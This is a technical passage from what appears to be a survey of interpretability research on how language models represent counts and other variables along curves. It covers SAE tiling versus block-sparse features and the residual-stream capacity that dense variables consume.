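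The encoding in the last row of the table has the shortest vectors, but it uses 150 dimensions for one variable. Gurnee and colleagues add that it would be sensitive to errors. If every count has its own axis, 42 is as different from 43 as from 142, so a small error in the estimate produces a completely different vector, whereas on a curve it produces a similar one.

Using more than two dimensions also sharpens the comparison. With a single circle and T = 155, the dot product is still 0.92 of its maximum when the count is ten characters away from the best match. With three circles of equal size that make one, two and three turns over the same 155 characters, it is 0.65.

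### Why the curve ripples

A smooth curve in a few dimensions can't make each count similar to its neighbours and unrelated to all others. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with points on a closed ring, and twelve points are enough to see the effect.

Suppose each point should have a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0 with the rest. Vectors with exactly these similarities need eleven dimensions. To fit them into five, one can write the similarity as a sum of waves around the ring. A wave with m cycles has weight 1 + cos(30° · m), which is 2 for m = 0, 1.87 for m = 1, 1.5 for m = 2, and then 1, 0.5, 0.13 and 0. The constant wave (m = 0) takes one dimension, and the waves with one and two cycles take two each, a cosine and a sine. Keeping these five dimensions gives the best approximation. The similarity between points s steps apart is then

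(2 + 3.73 cos(30° · s) + 3 cos(60° · s)) / 12

Dividing by the value at s = 0, so that each vector has length 1, gives:

| Steps apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended similarity | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In five dimensions | 1 | 0.77 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The similarity falls too slowly, drops below zero and then rises again on the far side of the ring, because the approximation leaves out the fast waves needed for a sharp drop to a flat zero. Engineers call this oscillation *ringing*. The points go once around one circle while going twice around another, so the ring looks rippled in three dimensions.

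The mean vectors, the probes and the feature directions in Haiku all show this pattern, as do GPT-2's position vectors. In the heads' comparisons, ringing slightly raises the scores of some wrong matches, but the softmax, which turns scores into attention weights, mostly suppresses these matches.

The effect does not depend on the method of approximation. Gurnee and colleagues also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same ringing.

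Building the curve from whole waves also lets a single linear map slide the curve along itself, as the boundary heads require, because moving every point one step along the ring rotates each circle by a fixed angle. An arbitrary rippled curve would not allow this. Haiku's curve is close to the wave version, since waves explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components do.

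The rippled curves that Gurnee and colleagues call optimal are optimal for the toy problem, in which they chose the intended similarities themselves. This result doesn't predict that Haiku should use six dimensions, which is just the number of principal components that reach 95% of the variance. Ripples also aren't a sure sign that a network is saving space. *Symmetry in language statistics* predicts the same kind of curves from patterns in how often words occur together, and reports finding them in simple word embeddings trained on Wikipedia.

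### The curve in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers looked for the curve in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested how well several model families predicted the newlines. Versions of GPT-2 predicted 12% to 20% of them correctly, while Pythia-410M, which is smaller than GPT-2 XL, predicted 64%, so size alone did not determine whether a model could do the task. T-Tech suspects that the training data made the difference.

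They then fitted a linear probe for the count at every layer and computed the principal components of the mean vectors at the best one:

| Model | Best layer | R² of the probe | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

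Like Haiku, the models that do the task well have a smooth curve ordered by count, and SAE latents that peak at different counts along the line. They differ from Haiku in depth, since no model had its best layer among the first two, and in the number of dimensions, since three components are enough where Haiku needed six. The difference in dimensions may come partly from the data, because T-Tech used a single line width and Gurnee and colleagues used many.

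The Gemma 3 models predicted 64% to 75% of newlines correctly, although the probe's R² for the 4B model was only 0.49, so a low R² doesn't mean that the count is missing. A high R² also doesn't establish that a model represents the count along a straight line.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) also examined this model in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. At layer 20, seven of the eight transcoder features that peaked clearly at some count followed the response of a single neuron. In Haiku, by contrast, attention heads build the curve.

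In Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, the helix makes one turn in about 155 characters, close to the maximum width of 150. This period is probably a result of the range that researchers fitted, unlike the periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number helices. If the true period were 155, the helix would make a second turn between 155 and 310 characters. But when Todd and colleagues extended the range to 300 characters in Llama 3.1 8B, they found no second turn in the same three dimensions, and the share of variance that an ideal helix captured fell from 0.69 to 0.18.

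Todd and colleagues confirmed that Llama uses the count. Removing the top three principal components at layer 5 raised the average line-break error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had no effect. But removing the three directions their probes found, which also contain a helix, had little effect at widths up to 150. The model therefore does not always depend on the directions that work best for probing a variable.

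They also trained Llama to bring its count closer to an ideal helix, without training it on line breaks. The average error over widths up to 300 fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training. Training the count to lie along a single direction worked nearly as well, with an error of 7.9. Inserting just the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. These results are much stronger evidence that a clearer count helps the model than that the count has to be a helix.

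The best evidence that the comparison by rotation is general comes from a different task. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences of a given number of words. Three attention heads in layer 18 read the target length, and their combined output grows as the end of the sentence approaches. Each head responds most strongly at a different distance from the end, as Haiku's boundary heads do.

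The same heads work without a stated length. In prompts with several random strings of equal length, the model stores that length on the token that closes each string. Replacing the activations there with those from shorter strings made the model end the next string early, at about the shorter length. The vectors for target length and current position lie on two similar curves. For two of the three heads, the vectors match best close to where position equals target, and the similarities show the same ringing as in Haiku. The replacement experiment shows where the model stores the length, but the evidence for the curves is observational because Dunefsky and colleagues did not move activations along them. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the Haiku study.

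## One curve or many sparse features

Ten sparse features, each covering a stretch of the line, reconstruct Claude 3.5 Haiku's curve for the character count almost exactly. This suggests a way to defend the sparse one-dimensional model while accepting every circle and helix found so far. Scalar features that are each active on a short stretch can together cover any curve, which researchers call *tiling*, and SAEs find such features in real models. Features that occur in similar contexts get similar directions, so a plot of them shows a smooth curve. On this view, the weekday circle is seven ordinary features whose directions overlap in an orderly way, and theorists don't need a new kind of feature.

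The defence of sparse features depends on four claims: sparse scalars can rebuild a curve reasonably efficiently, the tiles exist in the network and are not just a product of SAE training, co-occurrence is enough to produce the curves, and later layers use the tiles rather than the position along the curve.

### The cost of tiling

Suppose an SAE represents a circle of radius 1 using N latents whose directions are evenly spaced around it, and only one latent can be active at a time. The largest reconstruction error occurs halfway between two neighboring directions and equals sin(π/N), which is 0.31 for ten latents and 0.03 for a hundred. If two latents can be active at once, three directions 120° apart are enough to reconstruct every point exactly, because every point lies between two of them.

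Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a lower bound on the number of latents an SAE needs to represent a multidimensional feature. If the feature needs b dimensions and the SAE can use only j < b latents for it at once, reaching a relative error ε takes at least on the order of (1/ε)^((b − j)/j) latents. For a six-dimensional feature, cutting the error by a factor of ten multiplies this bound by 100,000 with one active latent and by ten with three. With six active latents, a set of six axes represents the feature with no error.

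These numbers don't rule out tiling, because the bound applies only when the feature's values fill a whole patch of the sphere in their subspace. A circle fills its plane in this sense, but a curve that winds through six dimensions leaves nearly all of the sphere there empty. The number of directions needed to cover a curve grows only in proportion to its length divided by the error. Tiling the character count therefore takes a manageable number of directions, and the number becomes very large only for variables that vary in many ways at once.

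### Tiles without a fixed place

Penalizing the size of an SAE's latents favors tiling a feature with many latents, regardless of what the network does. As with massive activations, the penalty is smaller when one latent points straight at a value than when two latents share it. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a feature that fills a sphere, adding a suitable direction to a complete set of axes lowers the loss as long as the penalty is not too large. Their proof does not cover TopK SAEs.

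Engels and colleagues trained small SAEs on points spread evenly around a circle. With two latents, both were active on every point. Because latents can't be negative, training moved the decoder bias away from the centre, and the latents supplied the offset from there to each point, with an average sparsity penalty of 1.93. With ten latents, the directions spread out around the circle, only some were active on each point, and the penalty fell to 1.27. A second run with a different random seed reached 1.28 with the directions at different angles. Rotating all ten directions together leaves the loss unchanged, so the data don't favour one arrangement over another.

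If tiles were the network's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should put the boundaries between tiles in the same places. On a continuous circle, nothing would make the two agree. This objection is weaker for weekdays, because seven latents that point at seven separate clusters fit better than any rotated set. Gupta and colleagues' evidence that the weekdays are seven states and not a continuous variable therefore supports reading that circle as a set of one-dimensional features.

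In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the best general argument that sparse features are definite objects. They assume that at most k of a network's features are active on any input, and that the matrix B of feature directions satisfies |Bv| ≥ γ|v| for some fixed γ > 0 and every vector v with at most 2k non-zero entries. This condition prevents two different sets of active features from producing the same activation. They also assume that every combination of k features occurs, with sufficiently varied values. They prove that no other dictionary of this kind can describe the activations exactly with fewer active features per input, and that any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many.

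They also prove that an SAE with too few latents should still learn the most common of these features if its sparsity is set suitably. Small SAEs should therefore share many features with all larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 latents had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal components. Some broad features split into narrower ones as the SAE grew, then reappeared in a still larger SAE.

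This is good evidence that many features are stable and one-dimensional, but it gives little reason to think the same of tiles. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, which violates the condition on B whenever k is at least 2. A dictionary covered by the theorem can therefore hold at most two directions in a plane, so it cannot hold ten tiles on a flat circle. The theorem also requires every combination to occur, but tiles on opposite sides of a circle never fire together. Curves could easily be among the 30% of features that did not persist, and a variable such as the position in a line has no obvious use in embeddings of whole texts.

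### What happens as dictionaries grow

Even if tiles have no fixed place, they might be a harmless way to describe a curve. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked what they cost the rest of the dictionary. They treated an SAE with N latents as dividing these among features, with nᵢ latents going to feature i, so as to minimize

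p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which feature i occurs, and Lᵢ is the loss on that feature. If every feature is a fixed direction that is either on or off, each feature can use only one latent, and the SAE learns the N most common features. A feature that forms a curve or surface can keep using more latents, because each new one reduces the loss a little more.

Suppose the loss on a feature falls as n^(−β) when n latents are assigned to it, and the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1 + α)). If β is smaller than α, the number of features found by an SAE with N latents grows only as N^((1 + β)/(1 + α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, increasing the number of latents tenfold yields five times as many features. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case where only the most common feature was a manifold. When β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million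 latents found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs are in this regime. The frequency of Gemma Scope latents falls with rank, with a slope between −0.57 and −0.74, from which they infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But under their formula the slope is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative and the harmful regime impossible. A second estimate, based on how language models improve with size, gives an α between 0.07 and 0.34. They measured a β of roughly 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions.

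When Michaud and colleagues varied the points' distance from the origin between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. This case is more realistic because the weekday and month circles in GPT-2 are really cones. The encoder is probably the cause. A latent with bias −b fires when r cos θ exceeds b, where r is the point's distance from the origin and θ is its angle from the latent's direction. With b = 0.95, the latent covers 18° on either side of its direction at r = 1, but 62° at r = 2 and nothing at r = 0.5. A bias that gives a narrow range of angles at one radius doesn't do so at others. The loss may therefore level off more because of the limits of simple encoders than because of the features themselves.

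In an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues found few latents with nearly identical directions, which is evidence against massive tiling there. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied known curves directly, using five types of SAE trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, and distinguished three outcomes. In *capture*, a few latents span the whole subspace and are active together everywhere on the curve. In *shattering*, different latents cover different stretches of the curve. In *dilution*, many partly redundant latents overlap and no small group accounts for the curve.

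The SAEs mostly showed dilution. The variance explained kept rising even when the number of latents was well above the dimension of each curve. On the curve for calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so fired every ten years, while others encoded the decade. A latent for years ending in 7 is sparse and easy to label, but it does not cover a single stretch of the timeline. Its ten-year cycle resembles the ten-step circle in the number helix. The SAEs therefore do reduce curves to sparse scalars, as the defence requires, but the result is much messier than one latent per stretch.

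The sets of latents that share a curve are also hard to find afterwards. Engels and colleagues had found the weekday circle by comparing decoder directions, but this approach did not correctly group the latents for colours, days and temperatures. Bhalla and colleagues did better with an Ising model, a method from physics. It estimates the coupling between each pair of latents, which is how strongly one promotes or inhibits the other after accounting for the rest. Couplings are positive between latents that span a curve together and negative between latents that cover separate stretches. The Ising model recovered the temperature and colour groups without labels, and found a new group for the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

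### A ring of months from twelve words

To show that co-occurrence alone can produce a curve, Prieto and colleagues built a dataset with no circular variable. Each feature was one of the 10,000 most frequent words in a corpus of Wikipedia text, excluding common function words. For each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, a feature had value 1 if its word appeared and 0 otherwise. They then trained the toy network of Elhage and colleagues to compress each block's 10,000 values into 1,000 numbers and rebuild them.

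The twelve learned directions for the months formed a ring in calendar order when projected onto their top two principal components. The raw data had the same ring, because January occurs with February and December more often than with August. The directions for words such as "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they occur with.

This overlap makes the interference constructive. If two words always occur together, one dimension can hold both, each with a weight of 1/√2. Each word's reading is then half its own value plus half the other's, so the interference supplies the missing half. In the trained network, "December" raises the reading for "Christmas". When all twelve months are present, their contributions almost cancel, so they do not produce a false reading for "Christmas".

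Prieto and colleagues call features *linearly superposed* when their directions overlap and a linear decoder can still recover them. A linear decoder recovers the months with an R² of 0.98, so they qualify. In the earlier example of two independent rare features that share one dimension, a linear decoder explained only half the variance. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours linear superposition. Keeping every word separate and filtering the interference takes a total squared weight of about 10,000, one for each word, while projecting onto the 1,000 most useful dimensions takes about 1,000. The two mechanisms coexisted in one network with 800 dimensions, where the 522 most frequent words were linearly superposed and 4,073 others needed the nonlinear step.

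A ring in a plot of feature directions therefore does not prove that there is a circular variable. Each month is a separate word in this network, and several can be present at once. The R² of 0.98 also suggests that the twelve directions spread over many more dimensions than the two in the plot, because a plane could hardly separate twelve words that occur in many combinations. In a smaller test with twelve features whose correlations formed a ring, the circle appeared only when the network had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, and with twelve, each had its own axis.

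Theory supports the claim that language statistics are enough to produce these shapes. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* derives the circle of months from the fact that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the result to other symmetries, including one that places stars and planets on a sphere, an arrangement researchers had already found in language models.

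But one result in *Symmetry* fits the defence poorly. The geometry survives even when every sentence that names two months together is removed, provided the embedding has a moderate number of dimensions. *Symmetry* proposes that an underlying variable controls all the co-occurrences. For months this would be the time of year, which also affects the use of words such as "snow" and "harvest". If so, the ring encodes a real-world cycle, and calling it a by-product of twelve separate words leaves out what orders them.

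### Presence and value

Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature. A *presence-coding* feature is a yes-or-no property, such as "this token is the word cat", that a linear classifier can recover. A *value-coding* feature is a real number, such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle, that a linear map can recover.

Both definitions describe what an outside reader could extract, and a single representation can satisfy both. If the twelve months are evenly spaced points on a circle, they are value-coded, because their coordinates are the cosine and sine of the month's angle. They are also presence-coded, because a linear classifier can pick the nearest point. If each month instead has its own axis, as in a pure presence code, a linear map can weight the axes to output the cosine of the angle or any other function of the month. So when a variable has few values, the definitions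 alone can't determine which code a representation uses.

Their experiments add what the definitions lack. Prieto and colleagues trained one small network on modular addition and another to judge in which direction one American city lies from another. Each pair of numbers or cities occurred only once, so there were no correlations to exploit. A linear map fitted to some of the cities gave the coordinates of cities it had never seen, with an R² of 0.98. If every city had an unrelated direction, such a map would have failed on new ones. They then removed parts of the representation and measured accuracy on the task:

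| What remains | City directions | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except those directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The networks relied mainly on the coordinates, even though the removed part made up over 90% of the dimensions. Under the tiling view, each city could still be described as its own feature, but that description would leave out the two numbers the networks use.

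In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) offer a reason why a network would represent a quantity along a curve. Layers read the residual stream through linear maps. If a quantity z between 0 and 1 is represented along an arc, a linear map can recover z, but not z² or other functions of it. To make every polynomial in z up to degree p available, the network needs a curve through p + 2 dimensions. A network that needs several functions of one variable therefore benefits from representing it along a curve that spans more than one dimension.

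If nearby values of a feature have similar directions and distant values less similar ones, in a way that depends only on the distance between the values, then distance along the curve is provably proportional to distance in the concept. In GPT-2, the order of the years 1900 to 1999 along the fitted curve had a rank correlation above 0.99 with their real order. The framework also allows a feature with a few separate values, in which case the "curve" is only a set of points. It predicts the shape of the representation from the structure of the concept, so it does not distinguish a ring of separate states from a continuous ring.

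### Blocks instead of directions

Researchers who reject the one-dimensional reading need an alternative that they can write down and test. Bhalla and colleagues call theirs the *additive mixture of manifolds*:

a = the sum, over the few features i active on the input, of mᵢ

Each mᵢ is a point on feature i's own curve or surface, which lies within a small subspace. If every curve is a ray from the origin, the model reduces to the sparse one-dimensional one. Bhalla and colleagues offer the general model as a concrete case to analyse, without claiming that networks satisfy it.

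Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, derive a matching method. Suppose each feature is absent with probability 1 − π and otherwise has coordinates drawn evenly from a ball in b dimensions. The most probable explanation of an activation is then the one that minimizes

½ (squared reconstruction error) + λ × (number of active blocks)

A block is the group of b directions that belong to one feature. Under *block sparsity*, the penalty depends on whether a block is active, not on where in the block the value lies. Rotating the axes inside a block therefore changes neither the reconstruction error nor the penalty. For a circle, this replaces the arbitrary placement of ten tiles with an arbitrary choice of axes in one plane, and the plane is the same in every run. Block sparsity only partly matches the additive mixture, because values spread through a ball are not confined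 to a curve. It finds the subspace, but the shape inside it has to be found by later analysis.

Fel and colleagues built three versions. One keeps the k blocks with the longest codes, one also requires the directions within each block to be perpendicular, and one shrinks every block's code so that weak blocks fall to zero. On synthetic sums of known lines, circles, spheres and tori, the best-matching block recovered 93% to 97% of a factor's variance on average, compared with about 53% for a standard SAE and a ceiling of 99%. The score favours blocks because it counts only what one unit reconstructs, and a single latent cannot rebuild a circle. The SAE's low score therefore shows that it splits factors across latents, not that the latents together lose them. The data also came from the model that block methods assume.

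Two other methods with multidimensional units did badly on the same data but much better after changes to their design. SMixAE's score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 when its latents could be negative and whole blocks were selected by length. MFA, which assumes that each activation comes from a single subspace, scored 0.38, but it scored 0.88 when Fel and colleagues let an activation be a sum of parts from several subspaces.

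The true features of real activations are unknown, so Fel and colleagues compared methods by description length, the number of bits needed to state which units are active, their values, the remaining error and each activation's share of the bits for the dictionary. Identifying the active units takes the most bits. With 8,192 blocks of three directions each and 16 blocks active, identifying the active blocks takes about 164 bits. Identifying any 48 of the same 24,576 directions individually takes about 497 bits, although both codes transmit 48 values.

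On DINOv3, a vision model, block codes were shorter than SAE codes at every dictionary size and sparsity level tested. The shortest codes used blocks of two to four dimensions. When Fel and colleagues allowed blocks of up to sixteen dimensions, the blocks still used about three on average. They suggest that this average may reflect the spatial nature of vision, so it may not hold for language models.

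A short description does not prove that a block holds one variable. Three unrelated scalar features that usually occur together would also have a shorter description as a block. The legal-contract features from the earlier example could form such a block, though each would still be sparse and one-dimensional.

Fel and colleagues study one case in which the variable is known independently. InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has neurons that detect curved edges at particular orientations. Each SAE latent also covers a narrow range of orientations, while a single block covers all of them. Three waves, with one, two and three cycles around the circle of orientations, account for 89% of the block's variance. Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate SAE features are an artefact of the method. But the network's own neurons also divide up the orientations, so the network itself has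 preferred directions in this case.

The evidence from language models is more limited. Dalili and Mahdavi trained a block version of the SAE on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In Mistral, they selected 77 SAE latents and 8 blocks that responded to month names. The top 12 latents carried 28% of the selected latents' activation, while the top two blocks carried 67% of the selected blocks' activation. In the main block, the average activations for the twelve months formed a complete ring in calendar order. In GPT-2, blocks predicted which words belonged to a concept from a few coordinates more accurately than SAEs did, but they reconstructed activations less well than SAEs with a matched budget. Comparing twelve directions with two subspaces favors the blocks, and the experiment doesn't measure whether blocks give a shorter description overall, as they did for DINOv3.

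### Tests that could decide

Some tests only require training more SAEs. If the features on a curve are sparse atoms, SAEs trained from different random starts should place them at the same points, and larger SAEs should keep them, as Peng and colleagues found for most features of embedding models. If the variable is continuous, the boundaries between features should move from run to run, and each feature should cover a narrower range as the dictionary grows. It would be useful to compare weekdays and character counts in one model, since separate one-dimensional features are much more plausible for weekdays. The sparsity level has to suit the model, because setting it too low distorts atoms as well.

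The dispute is about the network, but these tests only describe the dictionary. Prieto and colleagues tested the network more directly by removing everything outside a candidate subspace and measuring performance on the task. Engels and colleagues did nearly the same with their circle intervention for days and months, but its success is also compatible with seven separate states in a plane.

The strongest evidence comes from how later weights treat the values. To shift a position by ten, a network that represents positions as separate features must map each one to the right new position, and nothing it learns about 42 carries over to 43. If the positions lie on a curve made of circles, one rotation shifts them all, as in Haiku's boundary heads. The groups of neurons that add numbers in Llama 3.1 8B also act on whole circles. In both cases, the sparse features that tile the curve can be used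 to locate values on it, but they describe the computation poorly. There is no comparable evidence from the weights for weekdays, so seven sparse features remain a reasonable description of them.

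## The share of the residual stream that dense features take

A variable with a value on every token takes up space in the residual stream on every token, however researchers settle the dispute over curves and tiles. K such independent variables take up about K dimensions, whichever way their directions point. Counting them among the k active features instead gives a much larger estimate.

### One dimension per independent variable

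Take the earlier example again: a residual stream with d = 2,304 and k = 50 sparse features of value 1 on each token. A reading along one feature's direction has an error of √(k/d), about 0.15. Now suppose the network also holds K = 100 variables that change on every token, independently of one another, with mean 0 and variance 1. If their directions are random, each has a mean squared overlap of 1/d with any direction the network reads, so each adds 1/d to the variance of the error:

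error variance = k/d + K/d

The error rises to √(150/2,304), or about 0.26.

The network could instead reserve 100 dimensions for the dense variables and keep the sparse features in the other 2,204. The dense variables then add nothing to the readings. The sparse features interfere with each other slightly more because they share fewer dimensions, and the error is √(50/2,204), again about 0.15.

The network could also leave the dense variables in random directions and read each sparse feature with a vector perpendicular to all 100 of those directions. Removing the part of a feature's own direction that lies in the span of the dense directions gives such a vector, with 2,204/2,304 of the original squared length. Once the weights are scaled up to restore the signal to 1, the interference from the sparse features has variance k/(d − K), the same as if the network had reserved the dimensions.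 This works because the vector that reads a feature can differ from the vector that writes it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) points out that interference depends only on the overlap between one feature's reading vector and the other features' writing vectors.

With a threshold of 0.5 for calling a feature "on", the arrangements compare as follows. These are worked examples, not measurements.

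| Arrangement | Error of a reading | False alarms per token among 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| No dense variables | 0.15 | 34 |
| 100 dense variables in random directions | 0.26 | 2,500 |
| 100 dense variables in reserved dimensions | 0.15 | 45 |
| Random directions, with a readout that cancels them | 0.15 | 45 |

K independent dense variables cannot fit in fewer than K dimensions without losing information. Sparse features can share dimensions because they are usually off, but a dense variable has no off state. Shi and colleagues show that if K independent variables of variance 1 pass through b dimensions, a linear readout has a total squared error of at least K − b. A hundred variables in 80 dimensions therefore lose at least a fifth of their variance. Nonlinear decoding doesn't help if the variables are Gaussian. In that case, 20 independent combinations of the variables can change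 without changing the activation, and the other 80 combinations carry no information about those 20.

The same formulas show when reserving dimensions reduces the error. Leaving K variables of variance s² in random directions adds Ks²/d to the error variance, which is more than reserving K dimensions for them would add if s² > k/(d − K). In the example, s has to exceed 0.15, which is also the error that the sparse features cause in any reading. A weaker variable adds less error in a random direction than it would by occupying its own dimension, but the network could hardly read it through the noise from the sparse features.

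### Density in toy models

The small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained fit this argument. Networks whose features were never zero kept only the most important ones and gave them perpendicular directions. As features became rarer, the less important ones began to share dimensions first, and the most important did so last. Rising density therefore makes the network give its most important features their own dimensions.

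They also varied the density of a single feature. Five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, formed a pentagon in two dimensions. When one feature became denser, the other four moved away from it. When it became rarer, they moved closer, until the pentagon split into two opposite pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature.

Three features in a plane show why sharing dimensions fails when features are dense. Shi and colleagues place the features' directions 120° apart. If only one feature is on, a ReLU recovers it exactly, because the other two readings are negative. If all three are on equally, their vectors add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no features on. If the features are independent, all three are on together in one input in a million when each is on 1% of the time, and in one input in eight when each is on half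 the time.

Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension a feature gets with

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / (the sum over all j, including i, of (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²)

where Wᵢ is the feature's vector and Ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1. A feature that shares its direction with no other has D = 1. Each member of an opposite pair has D = 1/2, and each corner of a pentagon has 2/5. The values can never add up to more than the number of dimensions, a result of Scherlis and colleagues (2022) that Shi and colleagues review. If 100 dense features each have D = 1, all the sparse features together have 2,204 left.

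The formula can also be written as |Wᵢ|²/κᵢ, where κᵢ is the total squared weight that all features place along feature i's direction. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, use this version to prove that when a toy network uses its capacity fully, every feature lies within one of several mutually perpendicular subspaces. A dense feature with D = 1 has such a subspace to itself. But D depends only on how the vectors are arranged, so a high value does not guarantee that the network reads the feature accurately or uses it.

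In a simpler toy model with a quadratic activation function, Scherlis and colleagues also found that independent features share dimensions only if their kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a Gaussian variable. Kurtosis is the mean fourth power of a variable's deviation from its average, divided by the square of its variance, and it is high for variables that rarely stray far from their average. For a yes-or-no feature that is on for a share p of tokens, it equals 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3. This is 98 at p = 0.01 and falls below 3 when p is between about 21% and 79%. A feature that is on for 99% of tokens can share as easily as one that is on for 1%, since a bias can make "on" the default and leave only the exceptions to represent. The threshold applies to that toy model, but it suggests that density alone only roughly predicts whether features can share dimensions, and that the usual 10% cutoff for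 dense latents has no special significance.

### Correlated variables, offsets and yes/no variables

K is the number of independent directions of variation, which can differ from the number of variables a person would name. For example, the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a single variable but takes up six dimensions. Several correlated variables can also take up fewer dimensions than there are variables.

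When two features in the toy models always occurred together, the networks tended to make their directions perpendicular. If there was too little room, they placed the directions close together. If there was room for only one, they stored the sum of the features and dropped the difference. As the features became denser, the solution became the same as principal component analysis. Prieto and colleagues found another case where correlation saves space, in which the months were in linear superposition and a linear decoder could recover them.

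High correlation between dense variables may not save many dimensions. Suppose 100 dense variables have pairwise correlations of 0.9. Their shared component has variance 90, and the remaining 99 independent components have variance 0.1 each. This is above the threshold of about 0.02 from the condition above, so each component is still worth a dimension. At a correlation of 0.99, the remaining variances fall to 0.01 and a single dimension is enough. The network then loses the small differences between the variables, which matters only if later layers need them.

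A constant offset, which a bias can remove, costs no dimensions, but it does make the vector longer, which affects normalization.

Dense yes-or-no variables are a harder case because each takes only two values, so in principle any number of them fit in one dimension. If they have weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, every combination adds up to a different number. Limited precision restricts how many fit. If a coordinate has 16 distinguishable levels, it holds four bits, so 100 such variables would need at least 25 dimensions.

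A neuron in the next layer cannot undo such a code, because it only compares one linear reading with a threshold. Each threshold divides the space in two. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, but three yes-or-no variables have eight combinations, so at least one combination is misread. K thresholds can produce all 2^K combinations only in K or more dimensions, however the network encodes the variables. The limit is looser if some errors are acceptable. In 60 dimensions, 100 thresholds can produce enough regions for about 98% of the combinations, although this doesn't show that a network could arrange them usefully. For single neurons to read them exactly, dense yes-or-no variables need one dimension each, just as continuous ones do.

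### If dense features count towards k

Some measures of capacity don't account for how much of the residual stream dense features take up. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates how many nearly perpendicular directions fit into a model's residual stream, given its width and how much overlap the model tolerates. It treats these directions as a resource that token vectors and features share. A direction used on every token counts the same as one used on a single token in a million.

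Theorems about sparse features account for simultaneous activity through k. Including the 100 dense variables without any other change would mean raising k from 50 to 150.

Garg and colleagues study how wide a layer must be to represent m features so that one fixed reading vector per feature recovers its value with error below ε, whenever at most k features are active and their values lie between −1 and 1. A width on the order of k² log m is enough. Their construction uses feature directions whose overlaps are all below ε/k, so the total error stays below ε even if k active features all shift a reading the same way.

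They also prove that the width must be at least on the order of (k²/log k) · log(m/k). In a narrower layer, some reading vector overlaps by more than ε/k with at least 2k other features' directions. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so switching on the corresponding features pushes the error above ε. The same bound holds for yes-or-no features read with a threshold, so adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't avoid it. Compressed sensing needs a width proportional to only k · log(m/k).

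Tripling k multiplies the sufficient width by nine and, for 100,000 features, the necessary width by about six. But even without the dense variables, the construction by Garg and colleagues would need about 460,000 dimensions for its guarantee at ε = 0.5 and k = 50, more than real models have. These models presumably depend on the worst combinations being rare.

For typical inputs, the required width grows more slowly with k. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves that a width on the order of k · log m is enough with high probability if the directions are random and do not depend on which features are active. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, work out the exact constants for large networks, assuming random directions, exactly k active on-or-off features chosen at random, and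 a threshold on each reading. With the best threshold, every reading on a typical token is correct as long as log m stays below about d/(2k), where d is the width. Putting the threshold halfway between "on" and "off" reduces the largest possible dictionary size to the fourth root of what the best threshold allows.

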